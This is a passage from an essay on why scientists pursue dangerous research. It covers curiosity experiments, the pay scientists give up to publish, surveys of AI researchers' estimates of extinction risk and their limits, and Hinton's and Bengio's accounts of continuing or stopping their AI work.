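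Boredom, rather than curiosity, may well explain why people left alone with a shock device often use it. Eder and colleagues studied their motives in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*. Most of the people who shocked themselves tried all four available types of shock, and many said afterwards that they had been curious, for instance about how two of the shocks would compare. Fewer people used the device in a study that let them feel each intensity beforehand, as we would expect if they were curious. But a few people gave themselves a great many shocks, and they may have been testing how much they could endure.

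Hsee and Ruan's later experiments make boredom a less convincing explanation. In the second, each student had ten pens of each colour, and again they clicked more of the uncertain pens than of either other kind. In the third, each of 53 students saw 48 buttons on a screen. Buttons marked "nails" played fingernails on a chalkboard, those marked "water" played running water, and those marked with a question mark were equally likely to play either sound.

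Students with 44 question marks clicked about 39 buttons, while those with only four clicked about 28. The group with 44 was also less happy afterwards, and in general the students who clicked more felt worse, so clicking was not an effective way to amuse themselves.

Hsee and Ruan's last experiment, run online, is the most relevant to encouraging restraint. Participants could uncover pictures of unpleasant insects such as centipedes and cockroaches. As before, they uncovered more when they did not know which insect was underneath, and felt worse as a result. But when they first had to predict how they would feel about their choice, they uncovered fewer and felt happier. They could foresee the disappointment but had not thought about it until someone asked. Feynman described much the same thoughtlessness at Los Alamos.

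A moment's reflection may not have the same effect on scientists. Those participants had to predict only their own feelings about a picture they would see within seconds, and they had no reason to uncover it except curiosity. The physicists at Robert Wilson's meeting in 1945 did reflect on their work, but they continued it.

Hsee thinks the findings may apply to scientists. In Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us*, he asks whether people might manipulate the human genome or develop new weapons of mass destruction "just in order to satisfy our curiosity", without enough attention to the risks. His experiments with students do not answer that question.

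Other psychologists have since repeated and extended the insect experiment. *Uncertainty drives exploration of negative information across younger and older adults* (Yagi, FitzGibbon and colleagues, 2023) reports on 407 people across four studies. In the first, 35 Japanese students saw either the name of the hidden animal or a hint such as "Something like (but not) a mosquito". They chose to look at unpleasant animals 47% of the time when they saw only the hint and 32% of the time when they knew the name. In a later study, uncertainty had a similar effect on older adults.

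Uncertainty made no clear difference to how often the students looked at neutral animals. Yagi and colleagues conclude that people are keener to resolve uncertainty when they expect something unpleasant. But the students looked at neutral animals nearly 90% of the time even when they knew what they would see, so there was little room for uncertainty to increase the figure. They looked at unpleasant animals less than half as often as neutral ones, so the prospect of disgust usually put them off.

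### Gambling on a shock to learn a magician's secret

Hsee and Ruan's students had little else to do and did not know their exact chances of a shock. Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020), in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, showed people the odds and let them decline to gamble. Participants watched short films of professional magicians and, after each one, rated from one to seven how curious they were about how the trick was done. A wheel of fortune then showed their chance of winning, from one in six to five in six, and they chose whether to gamble.

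Winners received a token that might let them see the secret after the experiment, while losers received one that might lengthen the electric shock they expected at the end. In other rounds, participants gambled for food instead of a secret, after at least two hours without eating.

Lau and colleagues adjusted the shock until each participant found it uncomfortable but not painful. They then kept the electrodes attached throughout but never delivered the shock. Most participants seem to have believed they might receive one, since 89% of those asked rated their expectation of a shock at three or more out of five.

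People declined more gambles as the risk of a shock rose, but at any given risk they were more likely to gamble on a trick that made them more curious. In the first experiment, with 32 people, a one-unit rise in the rating roughly doubled the odds that someone would accept a gamble, with secrets and food analysed together. This effect did not clearly differ between curiosity and appetite. Of the 64 people whose brains were scanned in later experiments, two accepted every gamble.

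A further experiment with 29 people tested whether curiosity made the risk look smaller. The participants estimated their own chances before they chose. Their estimates tracked the odds shown on the wheel, and Lau and colleagues found no sign that more curious people were more optimistic. Curious people might take a risk because they see it accurately and accept it, or because they persuade themselves that it is small when they want it to be, which is called motivated reasoning. These participants saw the risk and accepted it. But they had a picture of the odds in front of them. Scientists who want to know whether their discovery will cause a disaster don't, and a vague risk leaves much more room for wishful thinking.

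In the scanner, one group saw magic tricks and another read trivia questions. While people looked at the trick or question, the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain, was more active if they went on to accept the gamble than if they refused it. When they made the decision, activity in the nearby caudate nucleus and part of the midbrain was also higher if they accepted. These regions belong to a network that responds to rewards such as food and money. The pattern was almost the same whether people gambled for food or for an answer.

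Lau and colleagues take this as evidence that curiosity produces what neuroscientists call "wanting", an urge towards a reward that can be stronger than the reward deserves. Loewenstein thought instead that people seek answers to relieve an unpleasant feeling. The scans do not show which view is right, because the researchers did not ask how curiosity felt and these brain regions are active in much besides wanting. The statistical link from curiosity through both regions to the decision was also only just significant (p = 0.044).

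### Real pain and small fees

Participants in the study by Lau and colleagues accepted the threat of a shock but never received one. Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023) did inflict pain in *When knowledge hurts*. Forty people watched a series of coin flips, each of which won them a larger or smaller sum. They could find out immediately which sum they had won only if they accepted a burst of heat on the forearm. They kept the money either way, and refusing the heat did not shorten the experiment.

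The participants accepted even the strongest heat, which they had rated as high pain, in nearly half of the rounds, and they accepted milder heat more often. They were also more willing to accept pain when the two sums were larger or further apart, although knowing the result could not change it.

Other researchers have found curiosity much easier to discourage. In *Counterfactual curiosity in real decisions*, people who had made a choice wanted to know what they would have got from the alternative, but their interest fell markedly as soon as the information had a minimal cost. Together, the two results suggest that whether people will make a sacrifice to satisfy their curiosity depends on what they want to know and what they have to give up.

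It is also unclear whether more curious people will accept more unpleasantness or pain to satisfy their curiosity. Hsee and Ruan say in their abstract that their findings are particularly relevant to scientists, whom they describe as a community with high curiosity. In Yagi and colleagues' first study, people who scored higher on curiosity questionnaires were not significantly more likely to look at unpleasant animals under uncertainty. Bode and colleagues also found no significant link between such scores and accepting pain. Both studies were small enough to have missed a modest relationship, but their results give little support to the idea that scientists' high curiosity makes them unusually vulnerable.

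All these participants risked only their own comfort. Dangerous research puts other people at risk, and no ethics committee would let a psychologist recreate that risk in an experiment. Scientists may be more careful with other people's lives than students are about brief pain to themselves. But students who click an electrified pen feel the shock at once and can stop, whereas scientists may never learn whom they have harmed, as Sakharov realised about nuclear fallout.

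The experiments also require very little commitment. Clicking a pen takes a second, and Loewenstein described curiosity as brief and impulsive. A brief impulse can explain why people give in to curiosity once, even when they shouldn't, but it does not easily explain why they would spend years building something harmful. Research may keep renewing the impulse, because each answer raises another question, but scientists still have many chances to reconsider. Finding out whether their interest in science survives that reflection requires looking at decisions they make slowly, such as which job to take.

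### What scientists give up to do science

Scientists who accept lower pay for more scientific freedom show roughly how much they value it. This value is hard to measure because the most able scientists tend to get offers with both more money and more freedom. An economist who compares different people may therefore conclude that scientists give up no pay for freedom.

Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing the job offers that the same biologist received when finishing a postdoctoral position. Firms that let their researchers publish offered 25% less on average. The pattern remained when he left out university jobs, but it appeared only when he compared offers made to the same person.

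Curiosity is only one possible reason for the discount. Stern distinguishes researchers' "taste" for science from the advantage to a firm, which may get earlier access to discoveries by taking part in open science. The biologists may also have wanted to publish because it would help them get their next job.

In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach later examined how much scientists differ by asking 1,400 junior life scientists about industrial jobs that did or did not allow them to publish. The extra pay they wanted for giving up publication varied widely, and some wanted none. So even if the average discount is 25%, some scientists may be willing to give up a lot of pay to publish and others none.

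Scientists who valued publishing mainly as a way to advance knowledge wanted more compensation than those who valued it mainly for their careers. More able and better-trained scientists also wanted more. Keeping results secret is a form of restraint, and if these answers are a guide, employers will have to pay the most for it to the scientists who are best at the work and care most about knowledge for its own sake.

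These studies measure how much pay scientists would give up for the freedom to publish, not for the chance to work on an interesting problem. A weapons laboratory can offer fascinating problems without that freedom, and many of the best physicists of their generation agreed to work under such restrictions at Los Alamos. The biologists also didn't have to weigh their freedom against harm to anyone else. Someone who would take a large pay cut to be allowed to publish might still refuse to publish instructions for making a dangerous virus.

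## How likely do AI researchers think a catastrophe is?

The biologists who took less pay for the freedom to publish had little reason to think that publishing would kill anyone. AI researchers may have such a reason, and many have told pollsters that AI could cause human extinction. Their decision to keep working needs much more explanation if they believe this than if they only gave it as a survey answer.

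### The 2023 survey

Most claims about what AI researchers believe come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. The best-known results are from October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, explains the survey's methods.

The survey team looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and found working email addresses for 18,459 people. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work. Of those people, 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%.

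Most questions went to a random part of the sample. This kept the survey short and let the researchers word similar questions differently for different people and compare the answers.

One question went to all respondents. They had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided a probability of 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome.

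Each respondent also received one of three questions about the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first covered any future advances in AI, the second covered only catastrophes that happen because humans cannot control advanced AI, and the third covered only the next 100 years.

| Question | Answers | Median | Gave 10% or more |
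|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The third row shows why these numbers shouldn't be quoted too precisely. Losing control is only one way AI could destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely than destruction by AI in general. Yet the people who read about loss of control gave the higher median. The two groups were made up of different people, and chance could explain a gap between 47% and 51%. The medians differ more because people tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of a group choose 10% or above.

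About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% (about a third of all respondents) still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

Journalists tended to shorten these results. In the survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 5% or more, and some of them gave it much more. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that a majority saw a 5% chance of an existential threat.

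### A median of 5% and a mean of 16%

On the broadest of the three extinction questions the median answer was 5%, but the mean was about 16%. Both figures are correct, and a small invented example shows how they fit together. Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities:

0%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 40%, 80%

The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, so it is 5%. The answers add up to 160, so the mean is 16%. The last two answers make up three quarters of that total. If the highest answer fell from 80% to 20%, the mean would drop to 10% and the median would not change.

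The median better reflects what a typical researcher thinks. The mean is more useful to someone who has to act on the advice of all ten and can't tell who is right, because the two alarmed researchers may have noticed something the others missed. Neither number describes a shared opinion. In the example, nobody thinks the risk is 16%, and the ten would disagree strongly about what to do.

People can therefore use the same survey to alarm the public by quoting the mean or to reassure it by quoting the median. The share of respondents who gave 10% or more is harder to misuse, because it doesn't depend on a few extreme answers or on whether the median respondent wrote 5% or 10%.

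### The people who did not answer

85% of the invited researchers did not take part, so critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to respond. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to this and other objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025.

Some of Grace's replies are strong. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit in disgust at the questions about extinction. Even in the worst case she calculates, where the least worried 5% dropped out and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the question, the median answer would still be 5%. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so committed activists cannot have made up much of the sample. In 2022, her team varied the logos and affiliations on the invitations, including those of groups known for worrying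 about AI, and the response rate did not change systematically.

Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 people who had not replied. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invited researcher. Neither gap seems to have affected the result much. The median answer to the extinction questions was 5% in both industry and universities, and well-cited authors were about as worried as everyone else. People with 20 years or more in their field were a little less worried, though 48% of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

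None of these checks measures the opinions of people who never opened the survey. If 58% of the 15% who replied put the chance at 5% or higher, the median for all invited researchers falls below 5% when fewer than about 49% of those who didn't reply would have done the same. That share is only about nine percentage points lower than among those who replied, and a gap of that size is plausible.

There is some evidence that people decline these surveys because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts gave those who did not want to take part a link where they could say why. Only twelve did, and two of them mentioned consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as attention going to long-term risks at the expense of existing problems. Twelve explanations from tens of thousands of invitations are too few to estimate how many people decline for this reason.

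The exact median could therefore be off, but the weaker claim that many AI researchers see a real risk still holds. More than 1,500 published authors put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or higher, and that would be true even if every researcher who didn't answer would have said zero. Grace similarly argues that the survey refutes the old assurance that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction.

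### Does the question suggest the answer?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after reading the questions. He complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective. On this view, asking thousands of people how likely extinction is makes it look like a serious prospect, whatever they answer.

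AI Impacts replies that the survey is mostly about other things. Half of the respondents considered more ordinary harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. This is a good answer to the charge that the survey dwells on doom, but it doesn't fully answer Dietterich's objection. A person who has to type a number may feel that zero is arrogant and one per cent dismissive, and so choose a number that means roughly "unlikely, but who knows".

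The wording of a question can change these estimates enormously. Grace and her co-authors cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who asked college graduates to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. Some first saw the odds of other rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of the people who got the plain question.

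Grace doesn't think the AI researchers' 5% was a clumsy way of writing one in a million. Someone who believed the chance was tiny and wanted to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1. Many people also gave 10%, 20% or more, and it would be strange if they all meant something minuscule. Those who had thought a lot about the subject, and had probably come across other examples of rare events, gave somewhat higher answers than the rest. Her argument shows that most respondents meant a small but substantial chance, but it doesn't establish how far their answers would fall if they first had to compare the risk of extinction with the risk from lightning.

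Grace also concedes that "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers both the death of every human and a world in which people live on without power over their future. Some respondents wrote in comments that they had the second outcome in mind, and she thinks literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability. A headline about AI wiping out humanity is therefore an unreliable summary, even when it gives the correct percentage.

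The survey's funding is a lesser worry. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which paid for it, also fund work on the dangers of AI. Grace says that money for such surveys is easy to find without having to please anyone, and that much of this survey's funding went to respondents to reduce bias.

### Forecasters and earlier polls

AI researchers know a great deal about AI but are not trained forecasters, and this shows in their other answers to the 2023 survey. When Grace and colleagues combined the replies, high-level machine intelligence had an even chance of arriving by 2047, but "full automation of labor", which sounds almost the same, had an even chance only by 2116. Respondents also gave later dates when asked how likely a milestone was by a given year than when asked which year it would reach a given probability.

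Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, give lower estimates than AI experts. In a 2022 study, Karger and colleagues asked both groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. There is no obvious way to settle whether the superforecasters' better understanding of probability matters more than the experts' better understanding of AI, because nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time to learn from it.

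Other polls of AI researchers give numbers in between. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two of the same conferences, and the respondents' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 327 specialists in language processing, and about 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In 2023 the Generation Lab, a polling firm, found that 72% of 216 computer science professors were optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end".

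These results conflict less than they seem to. A somewhat optimistic professor who gives extinction a 5% chance would count as an optimist in the last poll and as worried in ESPAI. The size of the worried group depends heavily on how worry is defined, but it is not a tiny fringe in any of these polls of AI researchers.

### Is 5% a belief?

Grace's best reply to the charge of self-selection comes from the respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The survey illustrated "very little" with the sentence "I can't remember thinking about this." Concern about AI can hardly have drawn these people in, and their median answer to the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for the whole group. This result is also the best reason to doubt that the number guides anybody's conduct, since people who had hardly thought about the subject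 gave it too.

But respondents who can't remember thinking about a subject had no view of it before the survey, and they worked out an answer in a few seconds. The 5% is what they were willing to say when asked. It is interesting that they did not say zero, but they can't have had this estimate in mind when they chose a thesis topic or accepted a job.

This suspicion is supported by the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes, which was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although the field changed greatly over that time. Perhaps researchers have a settled opinion that new evidence does not shift, or perhaps 5% is what people write when they think something is improbable but not absurd. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38% between 2022 and 2023, even though the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier.

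People who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions. Their answers are more likely to reflect real beliefs, but we can't tell from the survey whether thinking about the subject made them worried or whether they thought about it because they were already worried.

A belief that guides action should also show in a person's other opinions. Here the 2023 answers point both ways:

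- About 70% wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research.
- About 54% called the problem of AI systems doing exactly what people ask, and not what they want, very important or among the most important in the field. They did not in general think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.
- Asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose a slower one, 39% a faster one and 27% the current speed. Only 5% chose "much slower".
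- About 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

Respondents were most willing to support more safety research, which required nothing of them personally because society could pay for it and other people could do it. Most did not want the whole field to slow down, which would have affected their own work.

The worry may still be sincere. The median respondent gave a 10% chance to an extremely good outcome and 5% to an extremely bad one. Someone with those estimates could think the gamble worth taking, though that doesn't settle whether anyone is entitled to take it on behalf of everyone else.

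Campaigners are also suspicious of the numbers. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues against building superhuman AI, describes people in Silicon Valley trading their "p(doom)", or probability of catastrophe, "a bit like baseball cards". The campaigners say that a 5% chance of killing everyone should cause extreme alarm in anyone paying attention. They add that a high number can mean either that the world can't prevent a disaster or that it can but won't. A survey records the same percentage for both views, although only the second gives someone much reason to stop work.

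### What worries researchers most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) tried to avoid percentages. They thought that asking researchers to predict extinction treats them as prophets and hides how unsure they are, so they instead asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

In the summer of 2024 the team wrote to 99,516 authors of AI papers posted online since 2020, offering no payment. It analysed 4,260 replies, more than ESPAI received, but the response rate was lower. The published rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, while the replies analysed were about 4% of the invitations. The sample was also broader than ESPAI's, including more scientists who apply AI in other disciplines and social scientists who study it.

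The researchers sorted 3,718 answers to the open question by hand, giving each up to three labels. Malicious use was the most common label at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and lost jobs at 7.1%, while existential risk was at 3.4%.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam warns that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story". She sorted most of the answers herself, and found that a slightly larger group, 4.0%, feared that people would fail to control AI or align it with human values. Some of them may have been thinking of a catastrophe. Adding the labels for superintelligent or sentient AI, human disempowerment and unspecified safety fears brings the total to at most 12%, since one answer could carry several labels. Even on this broader count, extinction and closely related outcomes are a minority concern.

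ESPAI measured how likely researchers think extinction is, while the UCL survey measured what worries them most. Their results appear to contradict each other, and people who dislike one survey tend to quote the other, but both could be true of the same researchers. A researcher might put misinformation at nearly 100% and extinction at 5%, and name misinformation as the chief worry because it is happening already. If everyone in the field thought like that, ESPAI would report a median of 5% for extinction and the UCL survey would find nobody whose chief worry was extinction.

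Respondents to ESPAI, the survey known for its extinction estimates, reported day-to-day concerns similar to those the UCL team found. Grace and her colleagues asked some of them how much concern each of eleven possible harms deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals are wrong ranked only seventh for extreme concern, behind inequality and bias.

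O'Donovan and colleagues go too far in concluding that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal" technology rather than a potential superintelligence. Respondents could name only one worry, so their answers left out any others. On a separate question, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across the board, is inevitable. The survey did not define AGI, but people do not usually talk about a normal technology this way.

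The UCL result nevertheless suggests that most AI researchers do not have extinction on their minds as they work. That makes the typical researcher less like Oppenheimer in 1951, who had already called a weapon morally unacceptable, and more like the majority at Los Alamos, whom Rotblat described as content to leave the use of their work to others. About a quarter of the answers concerned what users might do with AI once it leaves the laboratory. Still, two thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects.

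Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than others to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%), but also much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. These are averages, so the people who feared extinction may not be the ones who wanted speed. Still, taking powerful AI seriously evidently does not make researchers as a group more cautious. Across the whole sample, four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour, according to Tech Brew (2025).

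### Newer surveys

ESPAI's 2023 answers are now three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the results are overdue. In July 2025, Grace replied to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that they "should be out soon". She promised them again in her October 2025 FAQ, which still included that promise in June 2026.

Smaller studies have filled part of the gap. In a 2025 study, 78% of AI experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different aims will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain part of their lack of concern, but people who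 are already worried also have more reason to read about the arguments.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 people rather than a questionnaire. They worked at leading AI companies or had published on AI systems that improve themselves. Because the sample was small and chosen for a wide range of views, it can't show how common any view is in the field. But the interviewees are much closer than the average conference author to the possibility under discussion, in which AI takes over AI research and progress becomes explosive. In 2023, the median ESPAI respondent thought the argument for such an explosion was about as likely to be right as wrong.

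The highest estimates come from people who work on these risks professionally. Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and the study of existential risk, attendees estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. That median is five times the usual ESPAI median, and the question covered a shorter period than any of the three ESPAI questions about extinction.

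Safety researchers know the arguments better than almost anyone, but they chose their careers because they found those arguments convincing, so their agreement adds little to the case. A survey of priests would find a high level of belief in God for similar reasons. Safety researchers' answers are more useful as evidence of how strongly they hold their views, because most of them have acted on their estimates by working on the problem. A safety researcher's 25% is therefore a different kind of statement from the 5% of a conference author who never thought about the question.

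An Australian and American team tried to collect expert opinion more systematically with a Delphi study, in which experts typically answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing what the others think. MIT Sloan describes the 272 participants as international experts on AI risk. They considered 24 categories of risk under different assumptions about prevention. Even with practical precautions over the next five years, they thought five of the categories were more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results (University of Queensland, 2026). Neil Thompson of MIT said that risks of that size would be intolerable in nuclear power or aviation.

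The study's "catastrophic" outcomes included financial and social harms as well as physical ones, with authoritarian takeover as an example. A 10% chance in this study is therefore not comparable with a 10% chance of extinction in ESPAI. Comparing them directly would make experts seem to have become more frightened, when they may only have answered a broader question.

Support for slowing down may have grown, although the two surveys that suggest this asked different questions. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, meaning work on the most advanced systems. In ESPAI three years earlier, 35% said slower progress would make them more optimistic. ESPAI asked about all AI progress, while the newer survey asked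 about frontier development, which researchers who work on something else can favour stopping without harming their own careers.

### Risk estimates and the decision to continue

The researchers whose restraint would matter most are hard to find in any of these samples. Only capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, could produce the machines respondents have in mind, and a few companies do most of it at the frontier. Yet 77% of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and researchers in industry were less likely than others to answer ESPAI. Some company researchers have published their own estimates. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, for example, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

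The surveys also didn't ask researchers with high estimates of risk why they continued their work. Grace asked how likely a catastrophe was, and the UCL team asked what worried researchers most. A respondent who gives 20% and works on larger models might be unable to resist the problem, believe that careful people should be the ones to solve it, or need the salary, and the results would not distinguish between these motives.

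*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (2026), a proposal for further research, is more relevant. It explores whether researchers at the leading companies would pledge to pause their work under certain conditions, which would require some personal sacrifice. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of such companies took a smaller step by signing a statement that asked the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development if necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

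For many of the other researchers, there may be no conflict between their estimate and their work. A computer scientist who teaches software to find tumours in medical scans can put the chance of human extinction at 10% and keep working with a clear conscience, because nobody expects that software to cause it.

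## What reasons do AI researchers give for going on?

People who work on the most powerful AI systems and think those systems might kill everyone face a conflict that a researcher who builds tumour detectors does not. Several have explained in public why they carried on or why they stopped. Their explanations have the usual weaknesses of testimony, but most of them spoke within months of the decision, not decades later like the physicists, and some were still doing the work.

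### Hinton's answers

In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, who then worked for Google, gave the main speech at a conference on AI at the Royal Society in London. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, recounts a conversation between the two men afterwards. Hinton said that he expected AI no sooner than 2070 and that "political systems will use it to terrorize people". Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research. Hinton replied that he could offer the usual arguments, but that in truth "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

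Hinton's remark is in one way better evidence than the recollections of Los Alamos, because he made it while he was doing the work, to a man known for warning about AI, with a reporter listening. He could also have given a more respectable answer. Demis Hassabis, the chief founder of the AI company DeepMind, had said at the same conference that his company would "solve intelligence" and then "use it to solve everything else", including disease, poverty and climate change. That was presumably one of the usual arguments, which Hinton implied were not his real reason.

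Hinton's answer was probably a stock one, though. The New York Times reported in May 2023 that when people asked him how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark about technically sweet things, but that he no longer did so. A stock answer may be true, but it is also a polite way to end an awkward conversation. Hinton's interests were also financial, since Google had paid $44 million for a company he had founded with two students.

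Hinton also had little reason to resist his curiosity in 2015. He worried that governments would misuse the technology, but he thought it was more than half a century away. When he decided that the danger was much closer, he stopped quoting Oppenheimer and left Google, at 75, to speak freely about it. By then he had already had his technical success, so he argued about it afterwards, as Oppenheimer said scientists do. We can't tell what he would have done if he had become as alarmed in the middle of the work.

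Hinton gave a different answer in the 2023 interview, when he expressed regret about his life's work. Fortune (2023) reports that he consoled himself with what he called "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. He was talking about work he had already done.

He has since talked more about other people's motives. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026), which Fortune first ran in another version in August 2025, quotes him as saying that short-term profits drive the companies' owners and curiosity drives the researchers. The curiosity he describes is modest. Researchers have "little goals", such as getting a computer to recognise things in images or make convincing videos, and they do not start by asking what will become of humanity. People with goals like these do not have to overcome any scruples, because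 that question does not come up in their work.

By the middle of 2026 Hinton was emphasising money and competition. In *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports Hinton telling a New York audience that if he had stock options and wanted to get to a trillion dollars quickly, he would build a huge computer and get on with it. He said that if he cared about the future of humanity, he might try many approaches in the hope of developing better AI.

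These answers do not necessarily conflict, because the first was about Hinton himself and the later ones about researchers and company owners in general. Only the first is direct evidence of how strong curiosity can be.

### Bengio looks the other way

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, has given a fuller account of his motives. *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023) describes how he came to doubt the work he had been doing since 1986.

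For most of that time, he writes, he just wanted to understand intelligence. He was betting that a few simple principles would explain it, as they do in physics, and he calls the work "a pure pursuit of knowledge, beautiful, but mostly detached from society". The problem was elegant, but a full solution still seemed out of reach. The systems were so far from human abilities that he did not think about dual use at all.

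In the 2010s companies took over much of the field, and Bengio began to think about its social effects, mainly the good ones. He worked on drug discovery and climate change and helped produce a declaration on the responsible development of AI. He also worried about discrimination and autonomous weapons, but regulation could deal with those without requiring him to change his research.

Bengio then read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about the danger of losing control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument intellectually but had not absorbed what it meant for him and his career. He still felt good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, and he kept trying to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately. He thought human-level AI was far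 away partly because they lacked that ability.

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. But within a month or two he was impressed, and its successor GPT-4 reasoned visibly better, probably without any new design principle. Bengio had spent more than two years on a method that might supply the reasoning these models lacked. He had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but now he put it at five to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He signed a letter that called for more caution with systems stronger than GPT-4. He also read more about AI safety and concluded nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

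Loewenstein's theory of curiosity implies that a problem attracts people most just before they solve it. Bengio thought he might be close to a solution, and this alarmed him because any danger would be close too. He may also have felt the attraction, but the danger mattered more to him. Other researchers in his position kept going.

He explains that he had looked away because accepting the argument would have meant questioning the value of his work, and so his own value. Curiosity is not his main explanation. "Most of us want to see ourselves as fundamentally good," he writes, and he thinks people brush aside the thought that they may have contributed to something terrible, or look for reassuring arguments.

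Curiosity draws people to a problem, whereas protecting their self-image stops them from asking whether they should be working on it. Someone who had spent 30 years on AI would have a strong motive to avoid that question even if they no longer found the work interesting. A fascinated newcomer would have a weaker motive to avoid it because they would have less to regret.

Bengio may be too hard on himself. In 2019 the best systems were still poor at reasoning, and a scientist who thinks a danger is decades away can reasonably leave it to others. When the evidence changed, he changed his mind within months. But his forecast that the danger was distant does not explain everything. He also says he had never considered that some knowledge might be dangerous, and a scientist can consider that whatever the timing. He suspects that biases still affect his thinking, and he urges people on both sides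 of the debate to examine their own motives.

### The same fear, different jobs

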